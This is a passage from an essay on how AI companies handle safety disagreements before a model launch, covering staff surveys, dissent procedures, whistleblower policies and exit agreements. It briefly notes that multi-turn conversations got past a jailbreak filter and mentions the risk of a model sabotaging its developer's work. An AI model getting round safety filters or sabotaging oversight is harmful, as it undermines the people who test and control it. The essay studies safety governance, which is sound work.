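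This comes much closer to measuring what a launch review needs. But it is a single experiment, and the participants had not designed the plan and would not suffer if it was delayed. The master's thesis *Improving Planning* (2017) tested people who carried out their own plans. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets did six short field exercises, using a premortem for half of the exercises and standard military plan evaluation for the rest. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, fixated less on one approach, and needed no more time.

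Even Klein has worried about the misuse of premortems. He co-wrote a paper about their use on Wall Street, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, and discussed it in Capital Allocators' *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*. A safety team's premortem has probably become a ritual when it lists only things like "insufficient testing" and "reputational damage", which are true of any launch and embarrass nobody. A premortem also does little good the day before a release. The team could have held one when it planned the filter test. Adding long conversations then might have taken red-teamers a few days without delaying the launch.

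### Assigning a critic

If nobody objects to a plan, the chair can ask someone to play devil's advocate and argue against it. Because the chair asked for the criticism, colleagues are less likely to think the critic is disloyal.

Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) tested whether such a critic can replace a person who really disagrees. In an experiment with students, they compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter prompted the others to produce more and better solutions than any of the advocates did, even the one the group knew believed the view she was arguing. In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the position they already held.

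A likely reason is that listeners treat the advocate's speech as a performance. They know someone asked her to disagree, so they don't have to wonder why an intelligent colleague would. They may also feel they have heard the other side. A sincere dissenter can't easily drop the subject, and she may know things that an advocate would have to invent.

An assigned critic can still be useful. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy generally led to better decisions than following an expert's recommendation. Both his evidence and Nemeth's come largely from laboratory tasks, in which sincere dissenters faced no consequences. At an AI developer, a sincere dissenter might say less than an assigned critic, who has permission to speak.

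The private estimates give the chair a better option: she can find the people with the highest and lowest numbers and ask them, or someone they trust, to present their reasons. She needs to appoint a critic only if everyone really agrees, and she should then have him test the model as well as argue. With two days and access to the model, he can try conversations of a dozen turns. If he gets past the filter, that result is useful whether or not he expected it.

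Anthropic has a permanent arrangement somewhat like this. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an Alignment Stress Testing team independently reviewed and criticised the report on the model's dangerous capabilities. The team's feedback went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer along with the report. Members of such a team can develop expertise in finding flaws and may come to believe the objections they raise, but they work for the people whose judgement they criticise.

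A company can also weaken a real dissenter by treating her as a devil's advocate. During the Vietnam War, George Ball, the US under secretary of state, opposed sending more troops. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, wrote in *The Atlantic* in 1968 that officials encouraged Ball to become the in-house devil's advocate. Ball and his colleagues could then feel that his objections had been heard, while the escalation continued. An evaluator who objects at every launch may end up in the same position, with colleagues who expect her objections and don't take them seriously.

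### Recording the minority view

Reviewers who still disagree after the discussion can write their own page, which goes to the executives with the recommendation. It should state what they think the decision should be, what evidence they rely on, and what result would change their minds. The majority can reply, but neither the manager nor the head of safety may edit the page. The executives then read the evaluator's own statement that the test could not have shown whether the filter fails, instead of someone else's line about limited coverage.

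A written record is also useful after the launch. If someone breaks the filter over a dozen turns, the company can see who predicted it and why. If nobody does, that counts slightly against the evaluator's estimate. The company can't learn much about anyone's judgement from one launch, since an event with a 60% chance fails to happen 40% of the time. Over thirty or forty estimates, though, it could learn whose warnings tend to come true, as long as it doesn't punish people for warnings that don't.

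There is little direct research on whether minority reports improve safety decisions. The case for them rests mostly on the idea that messages become more distorted as they pass up through an organization. The reports can also do harm. Executives may cite one as proof that they considered every view when they read only the recommendation. Cautious staff may attach an objection to every launch in case something goes wrong, until readers start to skip them all. As a simple safeguard, the decision-maker can write two or three sentences explaining why she rejected the minority's main argument. If the disagreement is serious and persists, the evaluator may need a formal review by someone who took no part in the decision.

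### Sixteen answers at Anthropic

Anthropic has used privately collected staff opinions to help make a formal safety decision. Under the policy in force when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. A model with that ability might speed up AI development so much that people could not manage the risks. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that the results could no longer rule out this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff.

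Anthropic's earlier staff surveys, including those about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, focused on the heaviest users. For the new model, it surveyed sixteen members of its technical staff and deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. The main question was whether, with better tools and supporting software, the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The company set no threshold in advance, but said it would expect many people in most fields to say yes if a model had this ability.

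Eleven of the sixteen thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of these last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic gave the result as 0 of 16.

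Outsiders can discuss this only because the company published both the original answers and the fact that it had followed them up. Although the company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, it called that finding "more tenuous than for any previous model" and decided to publish a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, which the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

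Critics still disliked how much depended on the survey. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz responded to Anthropic's reliance on it with "Yikes". In the second part of his review, he agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not lead to the right decision for a later model.

The most detailed criticism came from METR, which had seen the questions and a summary of the follow-ups. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers objected to several features of the survey:

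- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a person who saw a 2% chance and one who saw a 45% chance ticked the same box.
- The survey told staff that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model crossed the threshold, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".
- Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk.
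- Sixteen people is a small sample, and staff may judge AI's effect on their own work badly.

METR had reason to doubt people's judgement of their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge their effect.

METR also learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered it inaccurate to report that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and expected Anthropic to correct its Risk Report. It wrote that it would be more accurate to say fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

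Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because its own tests and months of public use had shown no sign of such automation. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, but it allowed publication and removed nothing.

The next survey had a different problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reported a fourfold increase in staff productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes the company for disclosing almost nothing about the question or how people answered it. Staff might have meant that AI was as valuable as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, or that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. The second claim is much weaker, because some of those tasks may not have been worth doing without AI.

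Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the factor was about 1.55 on the stronger meaning. It estimated that a true factor of four would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as dramatic. It suggested that a third party survey staff and managers, using the same definitions at every company.

### When a follow-up clarifies and when it presses

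Sometimes a follow-up is clearly necessary. If an employee says that a model could replace a junior researcher but also that it can't manage a week's work, she has probably misunderstood one of the questions, and leaving her answer as it is would mislead the people making the decision. In the eight-reviewer example, a coordinator might discover that the person who wrote 40% was estimating for the whole next year, while everyone else was estimating for three months.

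But the same conversation can make her back down. She has given the answer that complicates a launch, and now a colleague involved in that launch wants to know why. She may think she was the only one who gave that answer, even if four others did too. She can back down without embarrassment by saying she was thinking of an easier threshold, whether or not that is true. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

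One-sided follow-up distorts a result even when nobody feels any pressure. Suppose 20 people answer a survey, five of them believe that a model crosses a threshold, and one person in five misreads the question and answers wrongly. Seven people say yes: four of the five believers and three of the other fifteen. If the company questions only those seven, it corrects the three mistaken yeses and reports four, but never finds the believer who said no by mistake. Four is closer than seven to the true figure of five, but this kind of error always makes the model look less capable.

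Anthropic seems to have recognised the problem later. Some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made major contributions to research. According to the passages quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a LessWrong post, the company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. It added the caveat that it had focused on the positive claims. Such a check would have missed staff who overlooked a real contribution or dismissed one too quickly.

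A fairer follow-up would ask everyone the same neutral question, such as "What did you take the question to mean?" If that takes too long, the company can ask a random selection of people on both sides. Someone outside the launch team should conduct the follow-up. Each respondent should approve the written record of what she said, and the decision-maker should see her first answer, any revised answer, and her reason for changing it. For the Opus 4.6 survey, the follow-up would also have included some of the eleven people who said the model was unlikely to qualify.

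## Putting a disagreement in writing and getting an answer

If Wednesday's review doesn't address the evaluator's doubt, she can write it down and ask for an answer. A written objection can reach senior staff without anyone rewording it, but it can also go unread, so it matters who receives it and whether that person has to reply.

### What to put on the page

Her objection should fit on one page, because the people deciding may give it only a few minutes. It needs:

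- the claim, which is that the test could not have shown whether the filter fails
- the evidence, with a link to the test logs
- how sure she is
- the decision it affects, in this case Thursday's release
- the date by which someone has to act, which is Wednesday afternoon
- the result that would change her mind

A cautious employee might write something more like this:

> I have some concerns about the filter testing, which feels a bit rushed. I'm not sure we've covered every scenario. It would be good to look at this more closely in future.

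A busy manager can agree with all three sentences and do nothing. A stronger version also takes three sentences:

> The draft calls the filter robust, but according to the logs, all forty hours of testing were spent on single requests in English. Outsiders got past the last filter with a conversation of about a dozen turns. I'm almost certain the test can't rule out that attack, and I think there is about a 60% chance that someone will get past this filter within three months. Please hold Thursday's release for a week of testing with longer conversations in several languages. If those attempts fail too, I'll withdraw my objection.

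She gives two levels of confidence because a reader who finds 60% far too high might still agree that the test left a gap. If she gave only the 60%, people might spend the meeting arguing about that number.

The stronger version doesn't mention her manager. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has an unusually detailed procedure for professional disagreements. The agency asks staff to use job titles instead of names, describe what could happen if their concerns are ignored, and propose alternatives (NRC, 2023). The evaluator could suggest releasing the model on Thursday to a few trusted customers while the extra tests run.

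### Whom to send it to

| Recipient | What they can do | When to skip them |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Correct the draft before the review | He is hiding results or has punished people for objecting |
| Fellow reviewers | Check her facts and add their own | They may not see the information, or time is too short |
| The launch review | Order more tests or recommend a delay | No decision is pending |
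| Compliance officer or hotline | Investigate broken rules or retaliation | The dispute is purely technical |
| Board committee | Question or overrule executives | Someone below the board can still fix the problem in time |

The evaluator should usually start with her manager, even though the test is his. He may know of a second test she hasn't seen, and he will probably be less defensive if he hears about the problem before the executives do. But she should tell him her plan rather than ask for permission. If she says she will send the page to the review's coordinator at three o'clock, he can't stop it by failing to reply.

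The advice changes if her concern is about his honesty. If he had deleted a successful attack from the logs, warning him would give him time to cover that up, so she should go straight to compliance. If the head of safety had told him to delete it, she should go to the board committee, because nobody should receive, screen or decide a complaint about their own conduct.

Companies need to announce in advance that staff may skip a step in the chain of command, because people under pressure tend to follow the hierarchy. In January 2003, foam hit the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wanted pictures of the wing and drafted an email warning that the damage could be very dangerous. He never sent it, and later said he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The US Nuclear Regulatory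 Commission (NRC) expects staff to talk to their own managers before filing a formal disagreement, but lets them file without doing so if they have a good reason.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, recommends getting legal advice before raising anything, even internally. That is sensible for someone who suspects a crime or may go to a regulator, but an evaluator with two days to question a test plan mostly needs a colleague to check her facts.

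### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers breaches of law or company policy as well as serious health and safety risks. It bans retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith or takes part in an investigation. Staff can report anonymously through a 24-hour Integrity Line. According to OpenAI, its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle possible violations, and certain issues may go to the board's Audit Committee.

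OpenAI's previous *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbade staff to try to identify anyone who used its hotline anonymously. It also separated misconduct from concerns about business or policy decisions, and the 2026 version likewise separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. However, OpenAI's public description of the process gives no deadline for an answer and doesn't promise that any particular safety concern will reach the board. OpenAI's security team also questioned the safety researchers Wang, Korbak and Balesni before the company dismissed them, which could discourage some people from using a process that involves that team.

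Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the AI Whistleblower Initiative points out. Staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, an outside company, and the channel also seems to be open to research partners and outside evaluators. Anthropic has policies for other kinds of misconduct, but had not published them when the group wrote its analysis. The evaluator could clearly use this channel if her team had skipped a test that the scaling policy requires, but the team ran the test badly, so she would have to argue that a bad test amounts to a breach.

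Google's general code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's staff. It bans retaliation and offers a helpline that takes anonymous reports. Meta's code is similar. Because Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, their boards' audit committees must accept anonymous complaints about accounting, but that requirement doesn't cover complaints about a filter test. Neither code gives employees an independent technical review of a safety disagreement.

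Outsiders know least about xAI's policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company said it had one but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees. That is a weak reason, since a policy for employees can still be public. Without the text, outsiders can't tell who would investigate a report or whether the report could reach the board.

Contractors and former employees may get less protection than current staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked companies whether these people had fewer reporting channels, could report fewer issues or had weaker protection from retaliation. This matters for safety testing because red-teamers are often contractors, and they know best which tests they didn't run.

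### The campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) launched a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and then evidence of how well these work. It named OpenAI as the only leading developer that had published its policy. OpenAI had done so after the public learned of exit agreements that restricted departing staff from criticising it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published a policy.

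More than 30 organisations and experts, including Transparency International and the Government Accountability Project, backed the campaign, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies*. The Information reported that some companies were supportive but that the first reaction wasn't entirely friendly. Anthropic has since published its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI published its revised policy in January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative called OpenAI's revision the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies, but warned that internal policies rarely give staff rights they can enforce.

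Publishing a policy lets employees read the rules without asking anyone, though it doesn't prove that managers follow them. One insider told the group that they knew little about their company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. In a small team, asking the personnel department how to report a safety concern may reveal that you have one.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing. One expected subtle, indirect consequences rather than being fired. Employees in Milliken's study similarly feared damage to their reputations and relationships. The group hasn't said how many people it interviewed, but a company can easily check whether its own staff know the policy by asking them where they would send a safety concern.

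The group also cites research by Kohn and others, who found that internal whistleblowers bring more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal law. Keeping a complaint inside the company therefore doesn't guarantee safety. But the figure doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator, because most people report internally first. If 95 of every 100 whistleblowers started inside the company and those 95 brought 92% of the cases, reporting internally would be slightly safer.

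### Why a misconduct hotline is the wrong tool

A hotline works well for an employee who has seen a colleague falsify a result. An investigator can find out what happened and decide whether someone broke the rules. But the evaluator's manager broke no rule. He reused an old test plan to save time, and the draft accurately reports the number of hours and attempts.

If she reports her manager to the hotline, a lawyer or personnel officer might interview them both and correctly find no misconduct, but nobody would have tested the filter. The company would record her concern as unfounded even though she was right. Her manager would spend several weeks under suspicion and be less likely to admit to a shortcut next time.

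Hotlines also restrict who sees a report. OpenAI shares reports only with people who have a legitimate need to know, which protects the reporter and the accused. A technical objection needs more readers, because the engineer who knows that the new model handles longer conversations may not be among the people shown the report. Reviewers also need to ask the evaluator which logs she read and why she chose 60%, which is hard if she is anonymous.

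She would still need the hotline if her manager punished her for objecting, because retaliation is misconduct. But she needs to take the objection itself to someone who understands the test and has the authority to change the plan.

### How the nuclear regulator handles disagreement

A *differing-opinion procedure* gives a written professional disagreement an independent review and a written decision. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to concur and give her reasons. If the agency has already adopted the position, she can file a *differing professional opinion*. Under the same rules, the evaluator would start by refusing to concur, because her safety report is still a draft on Tuesday. She could file a differing professional opinion if the company went ahead.

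To file a differing professional opinion, an employee describes the agency's position, her own view and the consequences of ignoring it. She rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. She also lists her earlier discussions with managers and may propose reviewers. She can do all of this during working hours. If she wants to keep her identity confidential, a manager or the official who runs the programme can file the opinion for her and relay messages. The programme doesn't accept anonymous filings, but they may go to other parts of the agency.

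The programme official then screens the filing. He can reject it if the agency is still working on the issue, if another process deals with it, or if the same employee has raised it before and has no significant new information. He must explain a rejection and suggest other options. He can also bring the employee and the decision-maker together to look for a quick solution, but the formal review goes ahead unless the employee agrees to withdraw the filing.

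Next, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people. If the employee provided a list, one member comes from it. The chair can't be her immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss, and normally comes from outside the office that will decide the case. Panel members shouldn't have authority over her, and as far as possible they shouldn't have helped form the position she disputes.

The panel meets the employee and writes a short summary of her concerns, which she can correct. Her corrections prevent the panel from answering an easier question than the one she asked. For example, if the evaluator's panel wrote that she wanted "more testing", she could change this to "the test could not have shown whether the filter fails". The panel reads documents and interviews people, but it isn't supposed to consider the employee's motives or qualifications.

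The panel only makes recommendations. The procedure's main weakness is that the head of the office that produced the disputed document usually makes the decision. That person must give the employee the decision in writing, with reasons and any follow-up work. A dissatisfied employee has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners themselves. Contractors can file but can't appeal. An employee who loses must still carry out the work that follows from the decision.

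When the case closes, the employee who objected can ask the agency to publish the file, with or without her name. Managers decide whether to release it and what to remove. Staff can see on an internal website how each case ended, so anyone considering an objection can check whether earlier ones succeeded.

Staff can use the procedure to criticize safety work as well as a power plant. In the memo *Ad Hoc Review Panel*, Leeds (2008), then head of the NRC's reactor office, appointed three people to review one such case. An employee had objected to how NRC staff were closing a long-running question about whether debris could block a reactor's emergency cooling. Like the evaluator, the employee was questioning how colleagues had reached a reassuring conclusion.

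### From six months to a few weeks

The 2023 rules set a target of 135 business days, or about six months. The target included 10 days for screening, 10 for a quick solution, 10 to appoint the panel, 75 for its report and 30 for the decision. An appeal could add 77 days. The agency didn't always meet these targets.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for handling a differing professional opinion to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Objections to drafts had typically taken 59 days and should now take 11 to 15. In two trials, they took an average of 7.5 days. Staff use a new screening tool to rank each objection by its importance to safety, and they check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue. Reviewers now work only on the objection until they finish, whereas they used to fit it around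 their normal jobs.

Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the reviews would be just as thorough. He may be right, since leaving a review on a busy person's desk for weeks doesn't make it more thorough. But two trials are very little evidence, and the reform came in response to a law and an executive order aimed at making the agency more efficient. Having an outsider compare a sample of fast reviews with older ones would provide better evidence.

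Even 11 business days would be too slow for the evaluator, whose company plans to release the model in two.

### The State Department and NASA

American diplomats have had a Dissent Channel since 1971, when many of them disagreed with the Vietnam War. An employee can send a message criticising a foreign policy directly to the State Department's leaders. Under the channel's long-standing rules, the policy planning staff acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules ban reprisals. No independent panel examines the argument, and the department generally keeps the messages confidential.

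This arrangement suits policy disputes, where there may be no test to show who is right. In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left. Kabul fell on 15 August. A reply within 60 working days could have arrived well after that, so such a channel needs a faster route for urgent warnings.

NASA introduced a formal rule on dissent after the *Columbia* accident. A team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. If she dissents, she and the person responsible for the decision write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They take this document to the next level of management, and she can appeal as far as the head of the agency. In an emergency, they can present the disagreement orally, with everyone affected in the room, and document it afterwards.

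The joint document is especially useful for a safety team. The evaluator and her manager could probably agree within an hour that the red-teamers sent only single requests in English. The executives could then focus on whether that gap in testing justifies a week's delay.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam could still break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, publicly explained why he decided to launch anyway, and the shuttle returned safely. Scolese and O'Connor had recorded their objections but had not appealed, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged.

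One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since the foam might have caused a disaster only once in many launches. But he knew exactly what his experts feared and took responsibility for overruling them. The two officials who voted no were senior, and a junior engineer might have found it much harder to do so.

### Who uses these procedures, and what happens to them

NRC staff use the agency's two formal processes about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. That could mean staff settle most disagreements informally, as the agency intends, or that they are afraid to file.

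The results vary. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, began warning in 1991 about cracks in the tubes of reactors' steam generators. About ten years later, an advisory panel found merit in some of his arguments. Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed an objection in 2013 about the plant's resistance to earthquakes. The agency rejected the objection and his appeal in 2014. Whether the reviewers answered the main argument and how long they took are better measures of such a procedure than the share of objections that succeed, because a rejection can be correct.

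A rule against reprisals gives staff little protection if the people at the top openly resent dissent. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, sent the State Department a message in which his staff condemned their government's silence about mass killings by the Pakistani army. In a well-documented act of retaliation, President Nixon and Henry Kissinger had him removed from his post, and his career suffered for years. In 2017, when about a thousand diplomats signed a dissent against a ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries, the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program or they can go".

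The NRC has struggled with fear of reprisal for decades. In NRC (2002), a review panel recommended recognising people who file disagreements and taking steps to reduce that fear. The agency studied reprisal in 2018 and then drew up changes to address its staff's most common complaints. Its 2023 rules forbid managers to mark down an employee's appraisal for taking part, and also cover reprisals by peers. The programme can ask the agency's inspector general how many people have alleged reprisal and how many investigations confirmed it.

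### A version for a launch in two days

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a dissent channel for an imagined government project to build very advanced AI. She argues that the channel should resolve concerns, not just record them, and that a representative should speak for dissenters to protect their identities. She also wants technical staff to be able to trigger an emergency pause. These ideas could work at a company, though a representative can't hide a dissenter's identity if only four people know the facts in the objection.

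A developer that releases a model every few weeks would have to line up reviewers in advance. It could keep a list of perhaps fifteen people qualified to review safety disputes, with a few on call before each launch. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve developers a score of zero for involving internal auditors in their safety frameworks, so many companies may have no existing process to build on.

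In the evaluator's case, the timetable might look like this:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday noon | She files her page and copies it to her manager |
| Tuesday 2 p.m. | The official on call accepts it or gives a written reason for refusing |
| Tuesday 4 p.m. | The panel meets her and her manager, and they agree on the facts |
| Overnight | Red-teamers who didn't run the first test try longer conversations |
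| Wednesday noon | The panel sends half a page to the launch review |
| Wednesday afternoon | The decision-maker gives a written answer |

The panel could have three members. The evaluator proposes one, the head of safety proposes a second who had no part in the test, and the official on call picks a chair who reports to neither the safety team nor the product team. No member's bonus should depend on Thursday's release. An outside evaluator could fill one seat if the company has already agreed on what that person may see.

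If the overnight testers get past the filter, the dispute is largely settled, but a failed attempt shows fairly little, because outsiders would have months to try. In that case, the panel should say how likely it thinks the filter is to fail and whether a week of testing would change its mind.

During the review, the company should also pause the step that could cause the harm and let other work continue. The evaluator fears that strangers will misuse the model, so the public release should wait, but engineers can keep fixing bugs and writing documentation. If she feared that the model might sabotage the company's own systems, pausing the release wouldn't help, and the company would have to restrict internal use.

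The procedure also needs a rule for reviews that run late. A manager can defeat any objection by answering slowly if the release goes ahead automatically, while one employee can block the release if it has to wait indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to hold the release for up to five working days after a serious objection, unless the chief executive signs a statement explaining why it can't wait. The board committee should receive a copy the same day.

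### What a leader's answer has to contain

Leaders often reply to an objection with something like "Thank you for raising this. We take safety extremely seriously and have considered your feedback carefully." The evaluator can't tell from this whether anyone understood her point. A useful answer contains:

- the objection, in words that the writer accepts as fair
- the facts that the leader accepts and those she disputes
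- the decision, with her reply to the main argument
- the risk that remains, and the name of the person who accepts it
- any further work, with someone responsible for it and a date
- the result that would reopen the question, and where the writer can appeal

The chief executive might write, "I agree that we tested only single requests. We will release on Thursday to 50 existing business customers and hold the public release until the red team has spent a week on longer conversations. I accept the risk from the limited release, because we know these customers and can cut off their access within an hour. If any attempt gets through, the public release stays on hold until we fix the filter. You can take this to the board's safety committee."

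The evaluator may still disagree, but she can now check whether the company does what it promised. She can also point out a mistake in the answer, such as overlooking a customer that lets the public use the model through its own website. The other reviewers should see the answer too, because they need evidence that someone who objects gets a proper reply, especially if the company rejects her objection.

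### Weak and repeated objections

Some objections will be poor. An employee may misread a log, attack a colleague she dislikes or object to every launch on principle. The official who screens objections should check whether each one makes a specific claim, gives evidence and names a decision. He shouldn't judge the writer's motives, because a person with a grudge can still be right. If an objection is incomplete, he can tell the writer what is missing and let her refile it the same day.

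Repeated objections are harder to handle. The NRC refuses to reconsider an issue without significant new information, which is fair when the facts stay the same, but at an AI developer they often change. If the evaluator made the same complaint about the last launch and lost, her manager could call this one a repeat. But the new model keeps track of much longer conversations, so the same gap in the test is now more dangerous. The official should ask whether the earlier answer still holds for the new model. If it does, he can send it to her again with one sentence explaining why it still holds.

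A company should also count rejected filings and show the board committee a list of them. If the official rejects nine out of ten, the filings may be baseless, or he may be protecting the schedule. Committee members can read a few and judge for themselves.

### Delay, paperwork and lawyers

Critics say the NRC's procedure takes too much time on minor issues. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) held a workshop with former commissioners, senior leaders and staff, where participants objected that differing views could take up a disproportionate share of resources. They discussed ways to end a review early and to match the effort to the importance of the issue. King also complained about spending years on issues that matter little to safety.

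Reviewing objections needn't take much staff time. If a developer receives ten a year and three people spend two days on each, that takes 60 working days, or roughly a quarter of one employee's year. Delaying a launch is far more expensive, but after the short hold for the review, a launch is delayed further only if the decision-maker finds the objection convincing, in which case the company has presumably avoided a worse problem.

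The procedure could also make colleagues treat each other as opponents. People may stop thinking aloud if they expect to see their remarks in a file, and the evaluator may hold her position more firmly once she has signed it. Talking first, leaving names off the page and writing a joint statement of facts all help. The evaluator has also written down what would change her mind, so she can withdraw without embarrassment if the overnight tests and the panel's reasons persuade her.

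Lawsuits are a more serious worry. If someone misuses the model, lawyers for the victims could use her page to show that the company knew about the danger. A cautious company lawyer might therefore ask staff to phone instead of writing, or to send every doubt to the legal department, where few people would read it. Either would make the warning less useful. The company has a better defence if it can produce her objection with a prompt answer and the results of the tests that followed.

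## Contracts and laws that protect or restrain a critic

Suppose the chief executive rejects the evaluator's objection and releases the model on Thursday, and two months later the company dismisses her. Most American employees work *at will*, so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A disagreement about a test plan is usually a lawful reason. She can fight the dismissal more easily if her objection was a *protected disclosure*, a report that meets the legal conditions for protection from retaliation. Her contracts also limit whom she may tell.

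### What staff sign

A *confidentiality* clause bars an employee from revealing the company's private information, usually even after she leaves. A *non-disparagement* clause bars her from criticising the company, even if everything she says is already public. If the evaluator tells a journalist that the red-teamers sent only single requests in English, she breaks her confidentiality clause. If she instead reads the company's published system cards and writes that its testing looks careless, she doesn't break that clause, but she does break a non-disparagement clause if she has one.

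An employee's shares give the company another hold over her. She normally keeps those that have *vested* (the ones she has already earned), but at a private company she can sell them only when the company allows it. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. An engineer on that pay would receive roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity she may not be able to sell yet.

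### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose vested shares, which most people would assume they already owned.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision, though *Vox* found his signature on company documents that allowed it. After the press coverage, OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their non-disparagement clauses.

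Altman may well have been right that OpenAI never took anyone's shares. The threat could still keep people quiet, because few would risk most of their savings to find out whether a court would enforce such a clause. The secrecy also stopped former employees from warning colleagues about what they would have to sign.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In a passage quoted by LawAI, a research institute, they wrote, "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity." They said many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

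They asked AI companies to accept four principles. The companies have gone some way towards the first three:

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism about risks, and no loss of vested shares for it | Dropped the exit terms in 2024 | Promised in 2024 not to use such clauses against safety concerns | No specific public promise known |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Anonymous line; some issues may reach a board committee | Anonymous channel for breaches of its scaling policy | General anonymous helpline |
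| Freedom to raise risks publicly, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Many staff have done so, but the October dismissals made some wary | Staff have done so without known punishment | Staff have done so without known punishment |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other routes fail | No | No known promise | No known promise |

Meta and xAI are not known to have accepted any of the four requests. No company in the table is known to offer the full reporting route in the second request, which would take anonymous concerns to both the board and independent experts.

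The fourth request is much harder for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide for herself when the internal process had failed. OpenAI tells staff that they may report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and California's attorney general. It bans them from revealing trade secrets to anyone else, citing US national security.

### California's SB 53

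California's SB 53 was the first American law written specifically to protect safety staff at AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The archive AGORA reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

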